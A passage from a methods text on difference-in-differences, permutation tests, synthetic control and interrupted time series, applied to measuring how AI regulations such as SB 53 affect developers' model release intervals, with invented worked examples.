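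The difficulty is that there is only one such industry. In the invented example, suppose there are four covered developers and five uncovered ones. The average interval across all nine fell by 14.4 days:

(4 × 20 + 5 × 10) / 9 = 14.4

Of this, the rule caused 12.4 days:

(4 × 18 + 5 × 8) / 9 = 12.4

The remaining 2 days are the fall that would have happened without the rule. An analyst who sees only the total fall of 14.4 days can't separate the two parts, because there is no second industry for comparison. The analyst has to compare the industry with its own past instead, and could easily mistake a steady acceleration in AI development for an effect of the rule.

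### Bounding departures from parallel trends

Analysts usually defend the parallel trends assumption by checking whether the groups moved together before the rule. Roth and colleagues repeat an example of how this check can mislead. The average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, so an analyst who relied on the check could wrongly conclude that bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, make them grow.

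The check can also miss trends that were never parallel. Suppose a rule has no effect, but covered and uncovered developers drift apart by the same amount in every period. The drift before the rule is then as large as the false effect after it. If both estimates are equally noisy, a drift that the check detects half the time will also produce a false finding of an effect half the time, although the analyst expects one only 5% of the time. With two or three release intervals per developer before SB 53, the check would detect only a very large drift.

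Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the yes-or-no check with a range of effects. They assume that the violation of parallel trends after a rule is at most M times the largest violation before it, and report every effect consistent with that assumption.

Suppose the invented example has one earlier interval, which averaged 130 days for covered developers and 154 for uncovered ones. By the last interval before the rule, the covered average had fallen by 10 days to 120, and the uncovered average by 4 days to 150. The violation before the rule was therefore −10 − (−4) = −6 days. With M = 1, the violation after the rule lies between −6 and +6 days, and

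effect = −10 − violation

so the effect lies between −16 and −4 days. With M = 2 the range is −22 to +2, which includes zero. The conclusion that the rule shortened intervals survives up to M = 10/6, or about 1.7. Roth and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report this breaking point.

These limits are fairly wide even for an invented example with simple numbers. For the EU Code, the violation before the rule was 16.6 points, so with M = 1, signatories' scores in a later edition of the Index would have to rise by more than that relative to the others' before an analyst could conclude that the Code had increased disclosure.

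Rambachan and Roth also offer a version for groups that drift apart smoothly. If the 6-day drift in the example continued, the effect would be −10 − (−6) = −4 days. If the drift could speed up or slow down by as much as 3 days, the effect would lie between −7 and −1 days. This version suits a gradual difference, such as faster growth in computing power at large developers. Bounding the violation by its past size makes more sense when the concern is sudden shocks, such as a rival's unexpected launch, provided later shocks are no larger than earlier ones.

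*Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that the range can be misleadingly narrow when the two groups changed similarly before the rule. If both groups' intervals had fallen by 4 days before the rule, the earlier violation would be zero, and the range would shrink to −10 days at any value of M. Yet one pair of matching changes is weak evidence about later changes. The paper suggests that the analyst set the largest plausible violation directly. If launches often slip by 12 days for unrelated reasons, a limit of 12 days gives a range from −22 to +2 days.

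Anticipation also changes the range. If covered developers' extra 6-day fall before the rule came entirely from rushing to act before it took effect, the underlying trends were parallel, and Fenaroli's formula gives an effect of −10 + (−6) = −16 days. If none of the fall came from anticipation, the range at M = 1 stays −16 to −4. Evidence of why developers moved their dates would therefore narrow the answer.

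Rambachan and Roth's software accounts for sampling error in these limits, but it assumes that the estimates are roughly normally distributed with a known margin of error. With only four covered developers, that margin is unreliable, as Alvarez and colleagues warn.

The bounds do not allow for spillovers either, although an analyst can read them as a partial check. *Big Wins, Small Net Gains* (2025), a study of the arrival of new industries in Puerto Rico, uses the smooth-drift version to test both parallel trends and its own classification of which places were exposed. An analyst of AI rules can also add a range for spillovers directly:

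effect = estimate + effect on uncovered developers − trend violation

If the rule shortened uncovered intervals by 0 to 8 days, and the trend violation was at most 6 days in either direction, the effect on covered developers lies between −24 and −4 days. If the rule could also have lengthened uncovered intervals by up to 8 days, the upper limit rises to +4. The analyst then can't say whether the rule made covered developers faster or slower without knowing which way uncovered developers reacted.

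## Testing for an effect when one to five developers are covered

Chance could produce a gap between covered and uncovered developers even if their trends were parallel, nobody acted before the rule took effect and no rival reacted to it. The usual method of allowing for chance becomes unreliable when a rule covers only one to five developers. Economists have designed tests for such cases, but they need stronger assumptions and can detect only large effects.

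The examples in this section use eight invented developers. For each developer, difference-in-differences needs only the change in average release interval from before the rule to after it.

| Group (invented) | Change for each developer, in days | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five covered | −50, −30, −20, −5, +5 | −20 |
| Three uncovered | −28, −10, +8 | −10 |

The estimated effect is −20 − (−10) = −10 days. But the changes vary a lot within each group. Their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the group's average, is about 20 days.

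### Why the usual standard error collapses

A standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. If σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the changes among covered and uncovered developers, and N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of developers, then

variance of the estimate = σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀

and the standard error is the square root of this variance. Analysts don't know σ₁ and σ₀, so they estimate them from residuals, the differences between each developer's change and its group's average. The robust standard error, a common choice in economics, estimates σ₁ from the covered developers alone and σ₀ from the uncovered ones alone. This allows one group to be more erratic than the other.

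With one covered developer, the group's average change is that developer's own change. The developer's residual is therefore zero, so the estimate of σ₁ is also zero and the first term of the formula disappears.

Alvarez and colleagues simulate 100 uncovered units with no true effect and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. With one covered unit, the true standard error is √(1 + 1/100), or about 1, but the robust formula gives about √(1/100), or 0.1. In a 5% test, an estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is about 0.2 here. Chance alone produces an estimate that far from zero 84% of the time.

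| Covered units | False findings by a test that should make 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

The average squared residual tends to underestimate σ₁², and this bias shrinks slowly as more units are covered. Its expected value is (N₁ − 1)/N₁ of σ₁², which is half with two covered units and four fifths with five. It also varies a lot from sample to sample, so it is sometimes far too small.

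A standard error that pools the residuals of both groups gives roughly the right error rate in this simulation, even with one covered unit. It works because the simulated changes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and are equally variable in both groups. An analyst of AI developers would have to assume that both conditions hold.

### Using the uncovered developers' variation

Normality turns out to be unnecessary. Conley and Taber (2011), in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, use the uncovered units to learn how much a unit's outcome changes by chance. With one covered developer, their test has three steps:

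1. Subtract the average change among uncovered developers from the covered developer's change. This is the estimate.
2. Subtract the same average from each uncovered developer's change. These residuals show how far developers stray from the average without the rule.
3. Calculate the share of residuals that are at least as far from zero as the estimate. This share is the p-value.

When several developers are covered, the analyst compares the estimate with averages of several residuals. To get a confidence interval, the analyst subtracts a hypothetical effect from the covered developers' changes and repeats the test. The interval contains every hypothetical effect that the test does not reject.

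The test assumes that developers' changes are independent of one another, that chance affects covered and uncovered developers to the same degree, that there are many uncovered developers, and that the size of the rule's effect is not random. The test is still valid if one slow release tends to follow another at the same developer, because each developer contributes only one overall change.

Conley and Taber applied the method to Georgia's HOPE scholarship, which began in 1993 and paid tuition at the state's public colleges for students with good school grades. They compared Georgia with 40 other states and the District of Columbia, using data on 34,902 young people, and estimated that the scholarship raised college enrolment by 7.8 percentage points. The conventional 95% confidence interval was 5.8 to 9.7 points, but their method gave −1.0 to 20.7, which includes zero. When they studied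 all ten states that introduced such scholarships, the intervals differed much less. The conventional one was 2.8 to 7.4 points and theirs was 1.2 to 9.3.

They also tested the method on simulated data for 100 groups over ten periods. With five treated groups, the conventional test had a false positive rate of 16%, compared with 5% for theirs. But their test often missed real effects when few groups were treated. It detected an effect as large as the standard deviation of one period's new random shock 14% of the time with one treated group, 30% with two, 54% with five and 83% with ten.

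### An exact test for small groups

Three uncovered developers are too few to show how much developers vary by chance. Alvarez and colleagues modify the test to work with any number of uncovered developers, using a permutation test that reassigns the label "covered" among all the developers.

If the rule did not change any developer's release interval, the eight invented changes would have been the same whichever five developers it covered. There are 56 ways to label five of the eight developers "covered". For each labeling, the analyst calculates the difference between the average changes of the covered and uncovered groups. The difference is at least 10 days in either direction for 31 of the 56 labelings. The p-value is therefore 31/56, or 0.55, which means a 10-day gap would not be unusual if the rule had no effect.

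The p-value is exact if, without the rule, every developer's change would have been an independent draw from the same distribution. The actual labelling counts as one of the possible labellings, so with one covered developer and N uncovered ones, the p-value can't go below 1/(N + 1), however large the effect. The analyst therefore needs at least 19 uncovered developers to reach 0.05.

| Covered | Uncovered | Possible labellings | Smallest possible p-value |
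|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 2 | 21 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 3 | 56 | 0.018 |

In a two-sided test with equal groups, the smallest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of labellings, twice the minimum when no labellings tie. With two groups of four, swapping the groups gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction, so at least two of the 70 labellings always tie and the p-value cannot be below 2/70.

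Moving one developer between groups can determine whether a significant result is possible. With five covered developers and two uncovered ones, the test can reach the 5% level only if the actual labelling gives the largest difference among the 21 possible labellings. If one of the two uncovered developers turns out to be covered, or leaves the market, no data could produce a significant result. Adding uncovered developers that barely resemble the covered ones would lower the smallest possible p-value, but it would make the assumption of a common distribution harder to believe.

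### When some developers vary more than others

A developer that releases often has a steadier average than one that releases rarely. Ferman and Pinto (2016), in *Inference in Differences-in-Differences with Few Treated Groups and Heteroskedasticity*, show that differences of this kind can invalidate tests that borrow variation from the uncovered group. In their main example, the variance of a group's change is

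A + B/M

where M is the number of observations behind each average. B measures variation between individual observations and A measures shocks shared by the whole group.

For AI developers, M could be the number of release intervals on each side of the rule. Suppose A is 200 and B is 400. A developer with two intervals on each side then has a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 days), and one with 20 has a variance of 220 (about 15 days). If the covered developer has two intervals and many uncovered ones have 20, a test at the 5% level that ignores this difference will find an effect about 15% of the time when there is none. If the covered developer has 20 and the uncovered ones have two, that rate falls below 1%, but the test also misses more real effects.

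Ferman and Pinto correct for this by rescaling the residuals:

1. Calculate every developer's residual on the assumption that the rule had no effect.
2. Regress the squared residuals on 1/M, which gives estimates of A and B and so a predicted standard deviation for each developer.
3. Divide each residual by its developer's predicted standard deviation, which puts them all on one scale.
4. Give each developer a randomly drawn residual, flip its sign half the time, and multiply it by that developer's own predicted standard deviation.
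5. Recalculate the estimate, repeat many times, and see how often chance gives one as large as the real estimate.

The correction assumes that M explains the differences in variance and that the distributions otherwise have the same shape. In simulations, it was reliable with about 25 groups, one of them treated. With eight developers, the regression in step 2 would have only eight points, and one unusual developer could determine the result. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) adapts this method and Conley and Taber's to rules that start on different dates for different units.

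Another approach is to divide the difference between the groups by its standard error before permuting the labels. MacKinnon and Webb (2020), in *Randomization inference for difference-in-differences with few treated clusters*, find that this typically works better than permuting the raw difference when groups are unlike one another, though not perfectly. But Alvarez and colleagues show that, with few covered developers, the test can have the wrong error rate if the rule systematically affects some of them more than others, even when there are many uncovered developers.

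An analyst who can't estimate the difference in variability can still work out how large it would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose one covered developer's interval rises by 45 days relative to those of many uncovered developers, whose changes have a standard deviation of 15 days. If the changes are normally distributed, the result stays significant at the 5% level until the covered developer's standard deviation reaches 45/1.96, or about 23 days. The analyst can then judge whether that developer's changes could plausibly be about one and a half times as variable as the others'.

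### Sign-change tests

When several developers are covered, an analyst can estimate chance variation from their own changes instead of from the uncovered group's. A sign-change test subtracts the average uncovered change from each covered developer's change. In the invented data, this gives −40, −20, −10, +5 and +15 days. If the rule had no average effect and chance was equally likely to raise or lower a developer's change by any given amount, each of these numbers was equally likely to have had the opposite sign.

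There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign signs to the five numbers. In 14 of them, the average is at least 10 days from zero, so the p-value is 14/32, or 0.44.

Reversing every sign leaves the size of the average unchanged, so at least two combinations always tie for the largest. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

2 / 2^N₁

The smallest p-value the test can produce is 1 with one covered developer, 0.5 with two, 0.125 with four, 0.063 with five and 0.031 with six. The test therefore needs at least five covered developers to find an effect at the 10% level and six at the 5% level.

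The test allows covered developers to vary more than uncovered ones and the rule's effect on each developer to be partly random. However, it assumes that random variation is symmetric, which is doubtful for release dates because a launch can slip by months but can rarely happen months early. It also needs many uncovered developers. With only three, an error in their average shifts the numbers for all five covered developers in the same direction, so those numbers are no longer independent.

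In a simulation with 30 uncovered units, Alvarez and colleagues found that the permutation test detected effects more often than the sign-change test and two t-tests designed for few units. This held for every number of covered units they tried, from two to ten. All four tests had valid error rates in that simulation. With real data, the permutation test's advantage depends on whether its stronger assumptions are true.

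### The smallest effect that eight developers could reveal

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a t-test with five covered and three uncovered developers, normally distributed changes and a common standard deviation σ, the smallest effect that the test detects 80% of the time is about

3.4 × σ × √(1/5 + 1/3) = 2.5σ

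The multiplier is 3.4 because, with so few developers, the estimate must be about 2.4 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be larger still for this to happen 80% of the time. The permutation test requires an effect of roughly 2.9σ. With 56 labellings, it can reject the null hypothesis only when the actual labelling ranks first or second, so its false positive rate is at most 3.6% instead of the permitted 5%.

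To express this in days, the analyst needs a value for σ, and nobody appears to have published one for AI developers. Anthropic's two Opus intervals of early 2026, 70 and 42 days, have a standard deviation of about 20 days. If every developer's intervals vary that much, and the analyst averages two intervals before the rule and two after, then

σ = 20 × √(1/2 + 1/2) = 20 days

This is a rough assumption, based on two intervals from one product line. If it is right, a study with five covered and three uncovered developers could reliably detect an effect of about 50 days with the t-test or 58 days with the permutation test. If σ is 30 days, these figures rise to about 75 and 87 days.

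| Covered | Uncovered | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time by a t-test | In days, if σ is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.8σ | 56 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5σ | 50 |
| 5 | Unlimited | 1.3σ | 25 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.6σ | 31 |
| 17 | 17 | 1.0σ | 20 |

Leading developers release major models roughly every three months, so a 50-day effect would be more than half of a typical interval. The US executive order's review is unlikely to have an effect that large. A single 30-day delay would raise the average of two intervals by 15 days, an effect the t-test would detect about one time in seven.

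Low power also makes significant results misleading. With eight developers and σ at 20 days, an estimate must be about 36 days from zero to be significant. If the true effect is 15 days, a significant estimate will usually be more than twice as large. When many analysts study different outcomes and publish only their significant results, most of the effects readers see will be exaggerated.

### Why more models do not replace more developers

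Adding data on more models or more months increases power only by averaging out variation between individual releases. A reorganisation or a funding round can change the timing of every model a developer makes, and averaging over more of those models does not make that shock any smaller.

Adding intervals per developer has a limited benefit because it reduces only the B/M term in the formula A + B/M. With A at 200 and B at 400, raising the number of intervals per developer from two to 20 reduces the standard deviation from 20 days to about 15. The smallest effect that the t-test reliably detects falls from 50 days to 37. Doubling the number of developers instead, still with two intervals each, would reduce it to 31 days.

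Counting every model as a separate observation hides the problem. Suppose an analyst compares 500 small models from one covered developer with 500 from an uncovered one. A reorganisation at the covered developer adds 15 days to all its intervals, and the rule adds nothing. The analyst will find an effect of about 15 days with a very small standard error. Alvarez and colleagues explain that such an analysis precisely measures

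effect of the rule + shock to the covered developer − shock to the uncovered developer

and that nothing in the data separates the three. The Georgia study had the same difficulty. Its 34,902 young people couldn't show how much college enrolment in one state changes by chance.

Shocks shared by several developers cause a related problem. A shock that affects all developers equally cancels out. But if covered developers time their releases around one another, their changes will be correlated and five of them will provide less information than five independent ones. With a correlation of r between each pair, the number of independent developers that would give an equally precise average is

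5 / (1 + 4r)

If r is 0.5, the five developers provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A permutation test that treats them as five independent developers will produce too many false positives.

### What design-based tests assume

In a randomised experiment, a design-based permutation test needs no assumption about how developers vary. If a government had drawn five of the eight developers by lot, each of the 56 possible sets of five would have been equally likely, and that alone would make the p-value valid.

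Because SB 53 did not assign coverage by lottery, an analyst who permutes the covered and uncovered labels has to argue that all developers' changes would have had the same distribution without the law.

Ferman and Pinto note that even after a real lottery, if the draw happened to select the smallest groups, whose averages vary most, an ordinary permutation test will reject too often for that draw. One remedy is to exchange labels only between developers of similar size. Under SB 53 this would leave almost nothing to exchange, because revenue determines which developers have most of the duties. If no exchange is possible, the only labelling left is the real one and the p-value is always 1.

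The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the rule changed no developer's outcome, which is stricter than an average effect of zero. If disclosure leads developers close to their rivals to test for less time and those far from their rivals to test for longer, the average effect can be zero. But testing times would vary more among covered developers, and a permutation test may reject its null hypothesis more than 5% of the time. The rejection would be correct because the rule did change behaviour, but the analyst would be wrong to conclude that testing became longer or shorter on average.

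### Reading a null result

The rule may have had an effect even though the p-value in the invented data is 0.55. A 95% confidence interval based on the t-test runs from −46 to +26 days, so the rule could have shortened the average interval by a month and a half or lengthened it by more than three weeks.

The interval does exclude some effect sizes, so if companies had warned that the rule would add two months to every release, this result would be good evidence against that claim. To judge whether a null result is useful, the analyst has to decide how large an effect would matter and check whether the interval contains it.

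The lower a test's power, the less a null result should change anyone's mind. With σ at 20 days, the t-test would detect a 30-day effect about 40% of the time and return a null result the other 60%. If the rule had no effect, the test would return a null result 95% of the time. A null result is therefore about 1.6 times as likely if the rule had no effect as if it had a 30-day effect. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance of no effect at about 61% after a null result.

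Because SB 53 largely wrote existing practice into law, its effect on release intervals is probably too small to detect with so few covered developers. An analyst should calculate the smallest detectable effect before collecting outcomes and publish it with the result. If the smallest detectable effect is 50 days and nobody expects the law to change intervals by more than 10, the comparison isn't worth running as a test of whether the law had an effect.

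When several tests have believable assumptions, Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the p-value from each. If at least one of the tests is valid, using the largest p-value as the overall result keeps the chance of a false positive at or below the chosen significance level. The analyst should first exclude any test whose p-value can't get that low. With five covered developers, for example, including a sign-change test would keep the largest p-value above 0.06 even if the rule had doubled every covered developer's release interval.

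## Estimating what one developer would have done without the rule

Some rules apply to a single company, as the June 2026 directive against Claude Fable 5 did. Even when a rule covers several developers, an analyst may want to know how one of them responded. In either case, synthetic control can estimate the counterfactual from a weighted average of uncovered developers, with weights chosen to match the covered developer's past. Interrupted time series instead projects the covered developer's own trend forward. Few AI developers have the similar, unaffected rivals that synthetic control requires or the steady trend that interrupted time series requires.

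### Building a synthetic developer

Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, describes the method for one covered unit and several uncovered ones. Applied to developers, it has five steps:

1. Choose the donor pool, the uncovered developers that may enter the average. Leave out any that face a similar rule or had a large shock of their own.
2. List the predictors to match, such as past release intervals, revenue and computing power.
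3. Find the weights that bring the average closest to the covered developer's predictors before the rule. No weight may be negative, and they must sum to one.
4. Apply the same weights to the donors' outcomes after the rule. This gives the counterfactual, and the covered developer's actual outcome minus the counterfactual is the estimated effect.
5. Repeat the exercise for each donor as if the rule had covered it, to see how large a gap appears when there is no effect.

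Suppose a covered developer took 90 days between models before a rule, and two donors took 80 and 120. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the donors reproduce the 90 days. If the donors take 70 and 110 days after the rule, the counterfactual is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 110 = 80 days. If the covered developer actually takes 95 days, it is 15 days slower than its synthetic version.

Donor weights usually can't match several predictors exactly, so the analyst has to decide which predictors matter most. One way is to fit the weights on the first half of the period before the rule under different rankings of the predictors, and keep the ranking whose weights best forecast the second half.

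### The German precedent

In 2015, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller estimated what reunification in 1990 cost West Germany. They built a synthetic West Germany from a donor pool of 16 other industrialised countries. Austria received 42% of the weight, the United States 22%, Japan 16%, Switzerland 11%, the Netherlands 9%, and the other 11 countries zero.

| Before reunification | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Austria alone | Average of all 16 |
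|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person, dollars | 15,809 | 15,802 | 14,817 | 13,669 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 59.8 |
| Inflation, % | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 38.7 |

The weighted average also followed West Germany's GDP per person closely from 1960 to 1990, although the researchers had matched only its average level in the last ten of those years. The two diverged after reunification, and by 2003 GDP per person was about 12% higher in synthetic West Germany than in the real one.

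To check whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers built a synthetic version of each of the other 16 countries. A country that its synthetic version matched badly before 1990 will probably show a large gap afterwards too, so they compared ratios:

ratio = typical gap after 1990 / typical gap before 1990

West Germany had the highest ratio of the 17 countries, which gives a p-value of 1/17, or 0.06.

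Joseph Francis noticed that the study had labelled its GDP figures as constant 2002 dollars when they were current dollars. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), in *Erratum*, corrected the label and reported that adjusting for inflation hardly changes the results. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, still objects that the study dropped countries that did badly in the 1990s from the donor pool, which could exaggerate Germany's loss. Francis recalculated real GDP using each year from 1960 to 2003 as the base year for prices, and only 8 of the 44 versions gave a p-value below 0.10.

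If the choice of donors and price base can matter this much in a flagship study with 30 years of history, an analyst of AI rules should fix such choices before seeing any results. Synthetic control makes this easy, because its weights depend only on data from before the rule. An analyst could still publish weights for the New York law before it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Why a synthetic OpenAI would mislead

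An analyst can't build a synthetic OpenAI from the most natural donors, Anthropic, Google and xAI, because SB 53 covers them too. Most of the remaining donors are Chinese developers, Mistral and small American companies.

A leading developer would be hard to match even if all its rivals were available for comparison. In Dave and colleagues' benchmark records, OpenAI had the shortest typical gap between improvements, at 2.6 months, followed by Anthropic at 2.9. A weighted average of its rivals' gaps cannot be below 2.9 months, so the gap for a synthetic OpenAI would be at least nine days too long before any rule began. Abadie advises against using synthetic control when the fit is poor, which would rule it out for the developer that a legislature may care about most.

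A close fit can also be an accident when the history is short. In this invented example, two donors normally take 120 and 80 days between models, and the covered developer normally takes 90:

| Days between models (invented) | First interval before | Second interval before | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developer | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Donor A | 120 | 90 | 120 |
| Donor B | 80 | 70 | 80 |
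| Equal mix of A and B | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The mix matches both earlier intervals perfectly, but only because random delays and early launches happened to line up. When all three developers return to their normal pace, the resulting estimate is that the rule shortened the interval by 10 days, even though it had no effect.

According to Abadie, the possible bias from such overfitting grows with the size of the random shocks and shrinks with the number of periods before the rule, provided the fit is good. More donors make the problem worse because they add ways to match a short history by luck. *From DiD to SDID*, a tutorial on the effects of Brexit, used 86 quarters before the referendum to fit a synthetic Britain. The Opus line had only two complete intervals between its May 2025 release and the start of SB 53.

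*Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) recommends validation exercises. A common one is to fit the weights on early data and check them on later data. With two intervals, the analyst would fit the weights on one and check them on the other.

Having few donors also makes the weights unstable. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), in *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum*, refitted synthetic West Germany with fewer countries. When they adjusted GDP for inflation before fitting, the five-country weights barely changed, but Austria's weight in the two-country version fell from 76% to 53%. With three donors, correcting a single release date could shift the weights by a similar amount.

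The last problem is that donors may react to the rule. Abadie notes that reunification may have diverted demand and investment from Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands. If so, synthetic West Germany was itself poorer than it should have been, and the true loss was larger than the estimate. For developers:

error in the estimate = −(weight of rival 1 × effect on rival 1 + weight of rival 2 × effect on rival 2 + …)

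If a rival with a weight of 0.6 speeds up by 10 days because of the rule, the estimate is 6 days too high. The method tends to give close competitors the most weight because they are most similar to the covered developer. Dropping them reduces this error but worsens the fit.

The Fable 5 directive illustrates this for a single company, Anthropic. OpenAI and Google were not subject to it, so they could serve as donors. But some of Anthropic's customers probably moved to them during the 19 days, and the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in the same month. A synthetic Anthropic built from these two companies would reflect both events.

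### Synthetic difference-in-differences

A covered developer may be consistently faster than every donor but otherwise move with them. Synthetic control can't use such donors well, because it has to match the developer's level. *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018) proposes a method that only needs the donors to move in parallel with the covered developer. It also weights the earlier periods, favouring those that best predict the donors' outcomes after the rule. The estimate is

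(covered after − weighted covered before) − (weighted donors after − weighted donors before)

| Days between models (invented) | 1st before | 2nd before | 3rd before | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 80 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Weighted donors | 100 | 90 | 80 | 78 |

Plain synthetic control would compare 45 days with 78 and report an effect of −33 days. Nearly all of that is the gap that already existed between a fast developer and slow ones. Ordinary difference-in-differences averages all three earlier intervals and gives −6 days. If the time weights are split equally between the second and third intervals, when the gap was a steady 30 days, the new method gives (45 − 55) − (78 − 85) = −3 days.

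In the model behind the method, which *Synthetic Interventions* (2020) summarises, outcomes without the rule are a simple pattern plus noise. A few forces that all units share produce the pattern. For AI developers, those forces might include chip supply and new research. An analyst needs many donors and periods to separate the pattern from the noise. With little data, the method's penalty on uneven donor weights pulls it back towards ordinary difference-in-differences.

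The method helps most when the leading developer's outcomes fall outside the range of its rivals' outcomes and the analyst has a long record, such as monthly prices. It doesn't help if rivals react to the rule. When the rule covers only one developer, the method's significance test relies on variation in the comparison developers' outcomes, as Conley and Taber's does.

### Projecting the developer's own trend

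An analyst who trusts no rival as a comparison can use the covered developer's past. The usual regression for an interrupted time series is

Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − t₀) + e

Y is the length of the release interval, and t numbers the intervals in order. D is 0 before the rule and 1 after it, t₀ is the first interval under the rule, and e is the error. The first two terms describe the trend before the rule. The coefficient c measures the immediate jump in level, and d measures the change in slope.

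Suppose intervals had been shrinking by 5 days each time, so the old trend predicts 75, 70 and 65 days for the next three, but the actual intervals are 87, 85 and 83. Here c is 12 days and d is 3 days per interval, so the estimated effect is 18 days by the third interval.

The equation has to suit the rule. For example, a review that delays every release by 30 days lengthens only the first interval, so D should equal 1 for that interval alone. Abadie considers single-unit time series effective for estimating large, short-term effects but unreliable for later ones, because other shocks accumulate. Gradual or delayed effects are also hard to detect this way.

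The Opus record is too short for this regression. There were five intervals between Opus releases from May 2025 to May 2026. One spanned the date SB 53 took effect, which leaves two intervals before the law and two after. A regression with four coefficients fits four points exactly, whatever the law's effect, so there are no residuals for judging whether a change could be due to chance.

A longer record has another problem, because each interval may depend on the one before it. If a reorganisation slows a developer for a year, several long intervals follow one another. When neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over many intervals is about

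(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

times what the usual formula gives. At ρ = 0.5 it is three times as large, so an estimate that seems to be 2.5 standard errors from zero is really 1.4. Correcting for this requires an estimate of ρ, which tends to be too low in short records. With 12 intervals, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like about 0.3 on average.

The correlation can also be negative. If a developer plans a launch every 90 days and one slips by 10 days, the intervals on either side of that launch are 100 and 80 days. The usual formula then overstates the uncertainty of the average interval. The analyst should find out whether the developer plans launches for fixed dates before choosing a correction.

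### Counting releases and timing the wait

Releases are separate events, and a month usually has none or one. A Poisson regression models the expected number of events in each period:

log(expected releases in month t) = a + b·t + c·D

If c is −0.22, the rule cut the release rate to e^(−0.22), or about 80%, of what the trend predicted. The model assumes that a release is equally likely on any day of the month, whether or not the developer has just launched something. Flagship launches are probably more regular than that, and if so, the model overstates how much release counts vary by chance.

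Small counts provide little evidence of a rule's effect. Suppose a developer released four models in the year before a rule and two in the year after. If the release rate never changed, each of the six releases was equally likely to fall in either year, and a split at least this uneven would occur 69% of the time. Even if the developer had released no models in the year after the rule, the p-value would be 0.125.

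Waiting-time models, also called survival or hazard models, estimate the chance that a developer releases a model today given how long it has been since the last one. Their main advantage is that they can use intervals that haven't ended. Suppose that after a rule takes effect, a developer releases one model after 60 days and then nothing for the next 100. Averaging only completed intervals gives 60 days. But the developer has made one release in 160 days, so a waiting-time model that assumes a constant release rate estimates the average interval at 160 days. Leaving out unfinished intervals would hide the delay the analyst is looking for. This matters for any study in late 2026, because every developer's current interval is unfinished.

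### Inference from the developer's own past

With one covered developer, the analyst can judge chance by how far the developer strayed from its predicted path before the rule. Alvarez and colleagues describe an end-of-sample test that ranks the error after the rule among all the errors:

p = number of periods with an error at least as large as the one after the rule / total number of periods

The period after the rule counts in both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value, so the p-value can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of periods. With twelve quarters before a rule and one after, the minimum is 1/13, or about 0.077, so no effect, however large, could be significant at the 5% level. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, which gives it almost exactly twelve quarters before SB 53. To reach 0.05, an analyst would need 19 quarters before the law, starting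 in spring 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The test is too lenient if the analyst fits the model only to data from before the rule. The model then adapts to the random errors in those quarters, which makes them look small next to the error that follows. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, solve this by fitting the model to every period, including those after the rule:

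1. Assume an effect, such as zero, and subtract it from the outcome after the rule.
2. Fit the model to all periods together.
3. Rank the errors and calculate the p-value as before.
4. Repeat with other assumed effects to build a confidence interval, as in Conley and Taber's test.

The p-value can depend on whether the model is fitted only to the intervals before the rule or to all of them. For example, if a developer's intervals are 80, 90 and 100 days before a rule and 102 days after it, the model could be a simple average. The average of the three earlier intervals is 90, so the errors are −10, 0, +10 and +12. The last error is the largest in absolute value, which gives a p-value of 1/4. The average of all four intervals is 93, so the errors become −13, −3, +7 and +9. The last error now ranks second, which gives a p-value of 2/4.

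The conformal method is exact, even in short records, if the order of the periods makes no difference. In long records it is approximately valid even when neighbouring periods are related. With only 13 quarters, its p-value still cannot fall below 1/13, so the method cannot reject any assumed effect at the 5% level, and a 95% confidence interval would include every possible effect.

Waiting for more data lowers the smallest possible p-value slowly. When there are several quarters after the rule, the usual version of the test shifts them along the series as a block, wrapping round at the end, so there are as many positions as quarters in the series. At the end of 2027, eight quarters after SB 53, there would be 20 positions and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. By then the New York and Illinois laws will have been in force for a year. Switching to monthly data would triple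 the number of periods, but most months would have no major release.

### Has AI development been steady enough?

These tests don't require developers to resemble one another, but they assume that the distribution of a developer's errors stays the same over time (that the errors are stationary). If the model omits a trend, the newest quarter will often be the most extreme with or without a rule. Adding a linear trend to the model fixes this only if the actual trend is linear.

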